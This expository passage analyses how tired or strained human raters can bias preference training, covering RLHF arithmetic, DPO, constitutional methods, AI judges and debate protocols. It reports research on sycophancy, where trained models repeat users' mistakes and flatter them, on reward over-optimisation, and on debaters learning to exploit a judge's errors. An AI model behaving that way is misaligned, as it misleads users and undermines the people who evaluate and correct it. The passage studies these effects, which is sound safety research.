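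Suppose a vendor sends out short chat prompts in the morning and long medical questions in the late afternoon. The reward model learns about friendliness mainly from rested raters (β = 1) and about accuracy mainly from tired ones (β = 0.5), so it gives a point of accuracy half the weight of a point of friendliness. If answer A is one point more accurate than answer B but 0.7 points less friendly, rested raters would favour A by 0.3 points overall, but the reward model scores B higher by 0.2. The schedule has turned the tired raters' lower consistency into a systematic error in favour of friendliness, even though no rater had that bias.

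Standard training cannot allow for some judgements being less reliable than others, because it holds the rationality parameter β at one value, as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. As one possible correction, they propose letting β vary from label to label.

### Raters who lean one way

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk trace a directional shift through the pipeline in three steps. Let p₀ be the chance that rested raters prefer a particular response, f the share of labels that come from raters in an altered state, and δ the amount by which that state raises the chance. The average preference in the dataset is then

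(1 − f) × p₀ + f × (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + f × δ

Suppose rested raters have no preference between two responses, so p₀ = 0.50. If strained raters give 20% of the labels, and strain adds 0.15 to the chance of choosing the warmer response, raters choose it in 53% of comparisons (0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53).

To match a win rate of 0.53, the reward model must score the warmer response ln(0.53 / 0.47) = 0.12 points higher than the other. Rested raters rate the two equally, which would give a gap of zero.

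The last step is reinforcement learning. If λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model, the ideal policy gives each response the probability

new probability = old probability × e^(score / λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing this expression for one response by the same expression for another cancels Z. What remains is that a shift of 0.12 in the score gap multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(0.12 / λ). At λ = 1 the factor is 1.13, and at λ = 0.1 it is about 3.3.

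If the policy started out equally likely to give either response, training on this model would make it choose the warmer one 53% of the time at λ = 1, the same rate as the raters, and 77% of the time at λ = 0.1. Any λ below 1 amplifies the raters' lean. The table shows how the result depends on the inputs for two responses that rested raters consider equal.

| Share of labels affected (f) | Shift in those labels (δ) | Average preference | Reward gap | Change in odds at λ = 1 | Change in odds at λ = 0.1 |
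|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.15 | 0.503 | 0.012 | × 1.01 | × 1.13 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.04 | × 1.04 | × 1.49 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.12 | × 1.13 | × 3.3 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.575 | 0.30 | × 1.35 | × 21 |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe their values for f and δ as illustrative, and the values of λ here don't come from a real training run either. The derivation also treats δ as a fixed addition, which can't hold for lopsided pairs, since a response that already wins 90% of the time can't gain another 15 points. It assumes that the reward model fits this pair exactly, but a real one has to fit many thousands of pairs at once and will miss some. It also assumes that reinforcement learning reaches the ideal policy, but real training may stop well short of it.

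A reward gap of 0.12 changes which response scores higher only if the two were nearly tied. The bias matters mainly because it can recur. If strained raters favour warmth across thousands of prompts about grief or illness, the reward model may learn to score warmth itself highly.

Horter and colleagues simulated a much stronger lean. They took questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, such as the gambler's fallacy, and by default marked the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. A reward model that fitted those labels exactly would score the biased answer 1.1 points higher. They report that ordinary training on such labels collapses towards the biased preferences. Because they constructed the labels themselves, the experiment is evidence of what training does with a strong lean, but not of how strong human leans are.

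### Many raters, few independent ones

The calculation so far doesn't depend on whether the strained raters have anything to do with one another. Often they will, because vendors organise raters into teams that share managers, schedules and material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a formula from survey statistics, the Kish design effect, to show what this costs:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of raters in each cluster and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in judgements that comes from differences between clusters. Dividing the number of raters by the design effect gives the number of independent raters who would supply as much information. With clusters of 200 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so 1,000 raters who each give one label supply about as much information as 48 independent raters.

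The loss is large because averaging can't remove what a group shares, as with the raters who worked in shifts. Each cluster therefore counts as just under ten independent raters, however many people join it, so five clusters can never count as more than 50. The same 1,000 people in 100 clusters of ten would count as about 526.

Correlation does not change the average shift, which is 0.03 in the example whether ρ is 0, 0.1 or 0.2. It increases how far a particular dataset is likely to be from that average. For an evenly matched pair, the typical error in the win rate is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent raters and 7.2 points with 48. An auditor would therefore struggle to detect a lean of three points in data that can be off by seven. Because a developer normally trains on one dataset, the reward model also learns that dataset's accidental error, whatever its direction.

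No one has directly measured the intraclass correlation among raters in RLHF. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite studies of other clustered groups in which it was substantial, including for questions about attitudes and sensitive topics. A high value among raters wouldn't by itself indicate fatigue or mood, because a vendor that trains its staff to read the instructions in a particular way would produce the same correlation.

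### Sycophancy as a documented lean

Sycophancy is the best-documented case in which raters' preferences seem to push models in an unwanted direction. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in Anthropic's public helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from them. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, roughly matching a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

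With everything else equal, a single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by up to about six percentage points, so one feature's effect in real labels can be larger than the three-point shift in the worked example. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

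The effect on trained models was less clear. Sharma and colleagues used the preference model behind Claude 2 to choose the best of up to 32 responses. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen responses were less likely to change an answer to suit the user or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, however, models repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more flattering feedback. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so raters' preferences can't be its only source.

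Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation should increase or reduce sycophancy. They consider prompts in which the user has stated something false, and the model can either agree or correct the user. Mild optimisation makes agreement more common if the reward model scores agreeing responses higher on average than correcting ones, and less common if it scores them lower. Strong optimisation can reverse this effect, because a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores may then outweigh the average.

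The size of the shift also depends on how often the model agreed to begin with. Multiplying the odds of agreement by 3.3 raises the rate from 50% to 77%, but from 1% to only about 3%, so a model that already gives the right answer almost every time changes little.

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion or an objection from the user. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. When a model gave the highest-scoring of several candidate answers, adding candidates made it more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. This is good evidence that reward scores favouring agreement lead to sycophantic behaviour. It doesn't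 show that raters caused those scores, because the experiment didn't examine the labels used to train the reward models.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the labels in three datasets of human preferences and found a weaker preference for agreement than the usual account of sycophancy suggests. They used an AI grader to rate how far each response agreed with the user's claims, and whether those claims were valid. The preferred response was the more agreeable one more often than the rejected response was, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena users and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects judgements from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

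Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. In Anthropic's data, the margin in favour of agreement was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of the variation between datasets to how each project recruited people and what it asked them to judge.

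They also suggest that when data contain many valid claims, raters could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to agree in general. Rater state could have a similar effect. Even if distressed raters are right to prefer warm answers for bereaved users, the reward model might learn to favour warmth everywhere.

Sycophancy is an imperfect guide to errors from fatigue or mood. Many raters may prefer responses that match the user's beliefs regardless of their own condition, whereas a bias caused by fatigue or mood would come and go, affecting only some of the labels. The sycophancy research makes it credible that training can pick up a bias of a few points, but it does not establish whether fatigue produces one.

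### Whether a large dataset removes the problem

Tired raters have little effect when they supply only a small share of the labels. If only 2% of labels come from strained raters, the average shift in the example falls from 0.03 to 0.003, and even at λ = 0.1 the odds change by a factor of 1.13. Recruiting more people helps if the new raters work under better or more varied conditions, because this lowers f.

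If the new raters work under the same conditions as the old ones, f and the shift stay the same. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited labels, which removes sampling noise, and still find a biased reward. In their model, the reward gap comes from the preferences themselves. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that neural networks are often robust to random errors in their training labels, but that ordinary training does not remove errors that lean in one direction.

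A more serious version of the objection is that label errors may not matter much for the final model. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) offer some support in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run, using either preference labels from a crowd, with 50 people judging each pair of movements, or error-free labels computed from the task's true reward. In the first round, the two sets of labels for running matched only 58% of the time, yet the resulting running policies performed about equally well. The crowd's labels led to better standing and walking at that stage.

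The crowd's errors mattered later in training. After the last round of feedback, the figure that learned to stand from human labels reached 61% of the performance of one trained directly on the true reward, compared with 96% for the figure trained on error-free labels. By then all the movements were close to the target, and people found them harder to tell apart. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a small bias changes the choice only when two options are nearly tied. The same may be true of language models, whose responses become harder to rank as they improve, but the experiment involved no text and did not measure fatigue.

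Filtering the labels by agreement didn't help. Training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave worse standing and walking than training on 100 random pairs. People also agreed with one another more in the last round than in the first, when the human-trained policies were falling behind.

### Over-optimisation, with and without a reward model

Even a reward model trained on good labels makes mistakes, particularly about responses unlike those the raters saw. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so it tends to find those mistakes. The result is called reward over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while response quality levels off or falls.

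Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2022, using a large reward model in place of human judgement so that they could check the true quality at every stage. They found that quality followed a simple curve:

gain in quality = d × (a − c × ln d)

Here d is the distance the policy has moved from its starting point, measured as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ), and a and c are constants that depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data. The gain rises to a peak, then falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Errors from rater state would add to this problem, because over-optimisation can occur even when the labels are sound, and biased labels also give the policy a wrong target from the first step.

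Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, might seem to avoid both problems because it has no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It adjusts the language model directly, using the preference labels. But as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, the method still contains a reward. It takes the formula for the ideal policy, turns it round to express each score through the policy's own probabilities, and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry model:

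implicit score = λ × ln(new probability / old probability)

DPO merges two of the steps, but the raters' lean towards warmth still reaches the policy. If strained raters prefer the warmer response 53% of the time, DPO adjusts the policy until the implicit scores differ by 0.12. This raises the odds of the warmer response by e^(0.12 / λ), the same factor as before.

It doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 then judged the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point, and the curve from 2022 fitted the results well. With weak penalties, models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model was the most vulnerable. All three models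 are small by current standards, and Rafailov and colleagues say they lacked the computing power to test larger ones.

The kind of rater bias probably matters as well. DPO tends to exaggerate a preference for long answers, and Rafailov and colleagues found that weaker models relied more heavily on length. If tiredness made raters favour a simple feature, such as brevity or a confident tone, a model could learn that preference more easily than a subtle change in how raters judge arguments.

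Inconsistent ratings can also allow DPO to favour responses that nobody has judged. Suppose that a rater prefers A to B in the morning and B to A in the evening, and that nobody has judged a third response, C. Training on both labels pushes the model to make A and B equally likely, but doesn't determine how likely. The model fits the labels perfectly if it gives A and B half the probability each, but also if it gives nearly all of it to C. Rafailov and colleagues prove that there are infinitely many such solutions. In a toy environment with a single preference between two sequences, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. Nobody has measured how much contradictory labels from tired raters add to this in a real language model.

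## How constitutional methods depend on human judgement

One way to keep tired or upset raters from biasing a reward model is to have a model do the rating and have people write only the rules. Constitutional methods go some way towards this by removing most human labels about harm, but people still make several judgements that the rest of the method depends on.

### The method and the people in it

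The method Bai and colleagues published in 2022 has two phases. The first starts with a model already trained on crowdworkers' labels to be helpful. The developer gives it a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and it usually complies. The developer then asks the model to criticise its answer against a written principle and rewrite it accordingly. The developer can repeat these steps several times with different principles. Finally, the developer fine-tunes the original pretrained model on the revised answers.

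In the second phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt. An AI judge receives the prompt, both answers and one principle as a multiple-choice question about which answer is better. The training program records the probability the judge gives each option, so a confident choice counts for more than a hesitant one. A reward model learns from these probabilities and from the human helpfulness labels, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as in preference learning.

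People enter this process at five points:

| Point | What people do | Where their errors go |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Choose and word the principles | Into every AI judgement that uses the principle |
| Prompts | Write 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harm | Into the kinds of harm the model learns to handle |
| Helpfulness labels | Choose the more helpful of two responses | Into the reward model, and into the helpful model that writes the first answers and criticisms |
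| The AI judge's own training | Write the text it learned from and, in some versions, label its responses | Into the judge's choices |
| Checks | Supply test questions with agreed answers, and compare the finished models | Into the decision to trust the judge |

Raters' fatigue and mood can affect constitutional methods most directly through helpfulness labels, which work exactly as they do in ordinary preference learning. Less obviously, these labels can also affect the AI judge. Bai and colleagues found that the judge did better if it reasoned step by step before answering. For this they used the helpful model, which wrote better reasoning than a purely pretrained one, so in that version crowdworkers' labels had shaped the judge that was meant to replace them.

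Checks on an AI judge have a similar weakness. If the people who test the judge work under the same conditions as those whose labels trained it, they may share its errors and approve it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make this point about reward models, which developers usually assess by their agreement with held-out labels from the same group of raters.

### Constitutions in 2025 and 2026

Bai and colleagues chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, for research purposes. Laboratories now put far more work into writing such principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, a long document in which the company mostly explains its reasoning and asks the model to weigh competing considerations, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. Amanda Askell, who co-wrote the 2019 case for bringing social scientists into AI safety, wrote most of the text and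 led several rounds of revision, with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, for example by having Claude models write practice conversations based on it and rank possible responses against it.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it first published in 2024 and has revised several times. In deliberative alignment, a technique OpenAI introduced in December 2024, reasoning models learn the text of the company's safety rules and practise applying them. A judge model with access to the rules scores the results. At both companies, a small group of people writes the text, and models apply it on a larger scale than any group of raters could.

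### A few large judgements in place of many small ones

The method therefore replaces many small human judgements with a few large ones, at least for harmlessness, which makes passing moods harder to average out. Suppose that a person's state on the day typically moves their judgement by σ in either direction, independently of everyone else. The typical error of an average over n such judgements is σ/√n, which is 0.32σ for ten authors and 0.01σ for 10,000 labels.

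However, the figure for labels is too optimistic. A rater brings much the same mood to every label of the day, so if 100 people each give 100 labels in a single day, the data contain 100 independent moods and the error is 0.10σ. The figure for authors is too pessimistic, because nobody writes a constitution in one sitting. If ten authors each return to the draft on five separate days, and give each day's view equal weight, there are 50 moods and the error is 0.14σ. Under these assumptions the two methods are almost level. (In practice one author may do most of the writing, which pushes the error up again.)

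Rereading a draft the next day helps only with states that pass overnight, and does little about months of strain or a deadline that puts the whole team under pressure. Outside reviewers can help with these, provided they aren't under the same pressure. A constitution is also much easier to review than a set of labels, because anyone can read a principle and object to it, while one careless label is hard to spot among 100,000. Bai and colleagues wanted developers to be able to change the objective without collecting new human labels, which also makes a badly worded principle easy to correct.

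Reviewers can't easily foresee how a model will apply a sentence that looks harmless. The constitution's structure affects how much damage one bad sentence does. Suppose an author in a gloomy mood words one of the 16 comparison principles in the 2022 recipe so that the AI judge becomes 15 percentage points more likely to pick the more apologetic answer when it uses that principle. Each comparison draws one principle at random, so the average preference shifts by only 0.9 points, less than the three points in the earlier example of strained raters. If the mood had affected all 16 principles, the shift would be 15 points. A single long document has no random draw to dilute a bad passage, although other passages may counterbalance it.

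Authors' passing moods probably matter less than raters' do, because authors can take their time and have critics review their work. Their lasting values and blind spots matter more, because rest and rereading don't remove them. This argument is based on how the work is organised, and nobody has estimated σ for people who write principles.

Asking more people can make a constitution depend less on a few authors. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 US adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the group as roughly representative by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an online platform for group deliberation, to vote on proposed rules or add their own. The organisers then combined the contributions into a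 constitution in the format needed for training. According to Anthropic, about half of the values in this public constitution overlapped with those in the company's own.

The team then trained one model on each text. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that the model trained on the public constitution scored better on BBQ, a test of whether models fall back on social stereotypes, and that the two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The texts evidently affected some behaviour, but with only one model per constitution, the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from consulting the public or from particular sentences that a small team could also have written.

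Having many participants can reduce the effect of rater state. If 1,000 people vote on a rule in independent moods, the typical error in the average is 0.03σ, a tenth of the error with ten authors. The weak point is consolidation after the vote, when a few people have to decide which rules are duplicates and how to turn a popular opinion into an instruction.

### AI judges as raters

The other main argument for constitutional methods is that an AI judge's decisions don't vary with fatigue or mood. This is true in the narrow sense that a model's parameters don't change between its first comparison and its ten-thousandth, and nothing carries over between comparisons if each one starts a fresh conversation.

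In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how consistent such judges are. He had 12 models from four providers score 977 Portuguese student essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and fixed the main analyses before collecting data. Differences between a model's repeated scores made up only 7.8% of the total variation. Much of that came from the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's output is. At temperature zero, the cheaper models reproduced their own scores almost perfectly.

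The models differed much more from one another than each did from itself. Sunkavalli used simple averages and a Rasch model, which separates a rater's severity from the quality of the work. On average, the most lenient judge scored essays 30 points above the human reference and the most severe scored them 189 points below it, a spread of 219 points. Yet all 12 judges' scores had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A developer who chose a judge by its correlation with human scores would therefore not see how much the judges differed in severity.

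The Portuguese reference scores came from practice-essay websites that don't document their raters, so it's uncertain how far the AI judges were from human standards on those essays. The differences between the judges don't depend on the reference scores. For a better human comparison, Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays, each marked by two trained raters. The two raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the score range, while the averages of 11 AI judges differed by 15% to 33%. Some of that gap arises because 11 judges will span a wider range than two. After he allowed for this, the AI judges still varied eight to 15 times as much as the trained raters.

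Scores also changed between versions of the same product. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and in every pair the newer one was noticeably more lenient or more severe. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points, while moving to the newer version of Amazon's Nova Lite raised them by 125. Another model became unavailable partway through the study because its provider had classed it as outdated. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher who reached every model through a single cloud platform, so changes in how the platform ran the models may explain part of the shifts. In the study's favour, he also reported his failed predictions, including one that severity would change while agreement with people stayed the same.

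A judge's severity affects constitutional training only when it varies with the response, because severity that lowers both scores equally cancels out in a comparison. On two of the English essay sets, all 11 judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, which narrows the gap between good and bad work just as rater fatigue does. There was no such pattern on a third set, and on the fourth it was reversed, so a developer can't assume that a judge is equally severe on all responses.

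Uneven severity also appears in ratings of social media comments. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied a Rasch model to nine AI models that rated comments for hatefulness on a ten-question scale already used by thousands of human annotators. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median person did. Their strictness also varied with the group under attack. Every model had a lower threshold for flagging comments about Muslims than its general strictness would predict, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people. A uniform correction would not remove these differences.

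Sachdeva and Boudol also reversed the order of the ten questions. This clearly changed the ratings of four of the nine models, cutting the odds of moving up one step on the scale by 24% to 46%. These four models scored lowest on a general capability index, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

The order of two responses can also affect which one an AI judge prefers. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which judges favoured longer answers or whichever option came later in a list. In one of these studies, leading models had inconsistent preferences in about a quarter of difficult cases. Li and colleagues tested the effect of the grading scale by having twelve graduate students and six AI models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. People and models agreed most on the 0 to 5 scale and least on 0 to 10. On open-ended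 tasks such as judging summaries, the same model's scores could differ noticeably between scales, even after conversion to a common range.

Order, layout, scale and version are an AI judge's closest equivalents to rater state. Like fatigue, they can change the verdict on the same response, but a developer can see them and either hold them fixed or vary them on purpose, for instance by showing each pair in both orders. Averaging can't remove the bias that remains. In the survey formula from the previous section, raters who always err together have an intraclass correlation of 1 and count as one rater. The same is true of an AI judge that labels 182,831 pairs, so asking it again makes its answers more stable but no more accurate.

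### Agreement with people as a check

Developers mostly validate AI judges by measuring how well they agree with people. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, suggest that this misses something important, because people and models have trouble with largely different cases. They took 1,600 machine-written news summaries that eight people had rated on four qualities, and had 17 AI models rate them too. After they fitted a Rasch model to each group's ratings, the two sets of estimates of summary quality had a correlation of 0.37. The correlation was only 0.145 for the difficulty of ratings, measured by how far raters' scores stayed from the Rasch model's predictions.

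The pattern was strongest for consistency, meaning whether a summary matches the facts of its source. About 75% of these ratings were hard for the models, compared with 51% for people. Coherence showed the reverse, with 35% hard for the models and 57% for people. All 17 models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. When Cong and colleagues compared only the larger models with the three human experts, agreement on quality rose to 0.69, but agreement on difficulty remained close to zero. Stronger models might be better at spotting factual errors, but a good overall correlation doesn't show that an AI judge is reliable on cases a human checker would find easy.

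AI judges also differ from human raters on questions that divide people. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models on such questions, including moral dilemmas and matters of taste. When asked directly, the models often gave a neutral answer. When they judged two responses that argued for opposite sides, they were much more likely to pick a winner, although they could declare a tie. Human raters' labels would split near 50% on such a question, while an AI judge could consistently prefer one side.

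There is less support for the fear that AI judges favour models from their own family. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored about 450 transcripts on a scale from 1 to 5. The Claude judge rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models, but the other two judges also rated Claude models higher, by 0.39 and 0.35 points. After adjustment for how each judge used the scale, the remaining favouritism was 0.01 points. The comparison would not reveal a bias that all three judges share, which is a real possibility given the overlap that Shi and colleagues measured between AI models' errors.

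The choice of model also matters. Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, compared ten models, all now old, with expert essay raters. They recommended ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because these models scored accurately and had smaller rater effects.

### Inheriting a shift from earlier raters

An AI judge can't become exhausted, but it may have been trained on the judgements of people who were. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that a shift in raters' preferences could pass from model to model without human raters being involved. Strained raters prefer warmer answers, and training on their labels makes a model warmer. When a developer uses this model to judge responses for the next one, it prefers responses that resemble its own, so the next model also becomes warmer, although nobody who trained it was under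 strain. After a few rounds, it would be very hard to trace the preference back to the original raters' working environment, which may no longer exist.

The most doubtful step is the claim that a model that writes warmly will also prefer warmth in others. Li and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges give unnaturally high scores to text from the same model, which would support this claim. *Pressure Reveals Character* reports that judges showed almost no favouritism towards models from their own family, which counts against it, at least for those judges and transcripts.

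If the step does hold, the lean can grow, persist or fade, depending on how hard each round of training optimises. In the earlier example, raters chose the warmer response in 53% of comparisons. If each new model starts out neutral between the two responses and, once trained, judges exactly as it writes, then with a drift penalty λ of 1 every generation prefers the warmer response 53% of the time. At λ = 0.5 the rate rises to 56%, then 62%, then 72% over three generations. At λ = 2 it falls back towards 50%. Real models will not follow these assumptions closely, and developers make many other changes between generations, but the example shows that a small lean can grow once models replace raters.

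Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have designed a pilot study that could look for such a transfer. It compares three versions of the 8-billion-parameter model from Tulu 3, an open family of models released at different stages of training. The first has had only supervised fine-tuning, the second has also had direct preference optimisation, and the third has had further reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose emotional tone has attracted public attention, judged the newly generated comparisons for the second stage. If its judgements carry a preference for unconditional warmth, the second version should show more of that preference than the first. Testing the third version would show whether the preference survives further training.

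Each version would answer 200 prompts five times, for a total of 3,000 responses. Fifty prompts concern grief, abuse or other trauma, 50 concern loneliness or lost relationships, 50 are neutral requests, and 50 lie on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Software would then measure how early a response validates the user's feelings, how often it does so without conditions, and how much validation it offers for each suggestion of practical help. Ordinary friendliness should raise warmth on all kinds of prompt, whereas strained raters are predicted to raise it mainly on the distressing ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set the threshold in advance at a difference of at least 0.3 standard deviations that remains significant after correction for multiple tests.

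One acknowledged gap in the design is that GPT-4o also wrote some of the responses used in the first stage, so the baseline may already contain the effect, which would make any increase look smaller. The second stage introduces new data as well as a new judge, so a rise in warmth might come from the data. A cleaner test would start from one model and run the same preference training twice on the same pairs of responses, with labels from GPT-4o in one run and from a less effusive judge in the other. Even a clear result would show only that warmth can pass from a judge to the model it trains. Finding out whether GPT-4o's tone came from strained raters or from a deliberate choice by OpenAI would take records of the original raters and their working conditions. In the paper's version of 30 September 2026, the pilot is still a plan, with no results.

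## How debate depends on its human judge

In constitutional training, people do most of their work before the model starts to learn. Debate also needs people during training, because a judge has to decide who won each argument while the debaters are still learning from the results. A judge's fatigue or bad mood can therefore directly affect the reward the model learns from.

### From a verdict to a reward

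Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for questions too hard for people to answer unaided. The two debaters are often copies of one model. In the simplest version, the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0. Reinforcement learning then makes the winner's way of arguing more common. If several judges vote, each debater's reward can be its share of the votes, so a debater who wins six of eight votes gets 0.75 and the opponent gets 0.25.

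The judge doesn't have to know the answer, only to see whose claims held up under attack. The method assumes that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, because a liar has to keep a false story consistent while an opponent needs to find only one weak point. But a flaw counts against the liar only if the judge recognises it as a flaw, so whether the assumption holds also depends on the judge. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose rating a debate design by whether its most persuasive answer is accurate. This is a stricter test than the judge's average accuracy, because training pushes debaters towards whatever persuades best.

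Random lapses weaken the reward signal without reversing it. Suppose a rested judge picks the truthful side in 80% of debates. Honesty then receives an average reward of 0.8 and lying receives 0.2. If tiredness lowers the judge's accuracy to 60%, the rewards become 0.6 and 0.4, so the advantage of honesty shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2. Training still favours honesty, but it needs many more debates to have the same effect. Lying receives the higher reward only if accuracy falls below 50%.

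A tired judge who starts to favour something specific, such as the more confident speaker, does more damage, because the debaters can learn to provide it. Researchers call this judge hacking, meaning that the debaters get better at exploiting the judge's errors rather than at arguing.

### Errors in the verdict and errors on leaf questions

A judge can go wrong in two places. In plain debate, the judge reads everything and may pick the wrong winner. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, describes recursive debate as a way to extend the method to harder problems. In recursive debate, the debaters break the question into simpler subproblems, and the judge may get the last one, the leaf question, wrong. For example, a dispute over whether a program is secure might come down to whether one function rejects negative numbers, and then to the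 leaf question of whether a particular line of code does so.

A wrong leaf answer can spoil every conclusion that depends on it, while a wrong verdict spoils one debate. If a conclusion needs ten correct leaf answers, and a person independently gets each one wrong 2% of the time, at least one is wrong in 18% of cases, or 34% if the error rate is 4%. In practice, the debaters may argue down to only one of the ten, and the person's answer to it then decides every claim above it.

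*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), a theoretical paper, measures human oversight by how much of a transcript the judge must inspect, and concludes that a few inspections can be enough even for complex tasks. This could help with fatigue, since a judge with less to read should tire less, but a mistake in any one inspection would matter more.

According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the best existing debate protocol works for all problems that split into subproblems in a sufficiently stable way. Roughly, stability means that small changes in the answers to the subproblems don't overturn the main conclusion. AISI doubts that researchers will always be able to prove stability and wants experiments in which people take part in debates with small disturbances. Slight changes in a judge's answers over a long shift would be a natural disturbance to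 try.

The direction of a judge's errors also matters, because a judge that accepts wrong answers more often than it rejects right ones rewards plausible wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested AI judges and found that in 14 of 20 combinations, at least 70% of wrong verdicts came from accepting a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right one. In one set of 982 debates, the judge accepted a wrong answer 13.5% of the time and rejected a right one 3.4% of the time.

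### What repeated judging can fix

The obvious remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several. Suppose five judges each pick the wrong winner 20% of the time, independently of one another. A majority verdict is wrong only if at least three of them are wrong:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

If five judges each err on 20% of debates and their errors are independent, a majority vote reduces the error rate to 5.8%. If all five err on the same debates, the rate stays at 20%.

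Real panels lie somewhere in between. Suppose that in 10% of debates something fools every judge, and that in the rest each judge errs independently about 11% of the time. Each judge is still wrong 20% of the time, but the majority of five is now wrong in 11% of debates. A panel of 500 would still be wrong in 10%.

AI juries come close to the worst case, in which all the judges make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on judging whether answers were correct. The best jury of three was 89.61% accurate, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single model, because the strongest models shared most of their mistakes. Human judges should share fewer, unless they are all tired from working the same shift.

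### Arguments that survive some wrong answers

In May 2025, Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposed a way for debate to tolerate judges who are consistently wrong about some things. It starts from an ideal procedure that would answer a hard question by asking a person a great many small questions and combining the answers. Running this procedure in full is infeasible, so debate serves as a shortcut that skips most of the steps.

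The person in this model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Repeating the question deals with random errors, but where the person is consistently wrong, the procedure has to reach its conclusion through other questions. Irving considers this demanding, so he replaces it with the weaker assumption that the person is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions and nobody knows which ones.

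The debate then needs a rule that accounts for this. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all possible questions. Whenever the person is asked a marked question, Bob can change the answer to anything he likes. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that works whichever answers Bob changes.

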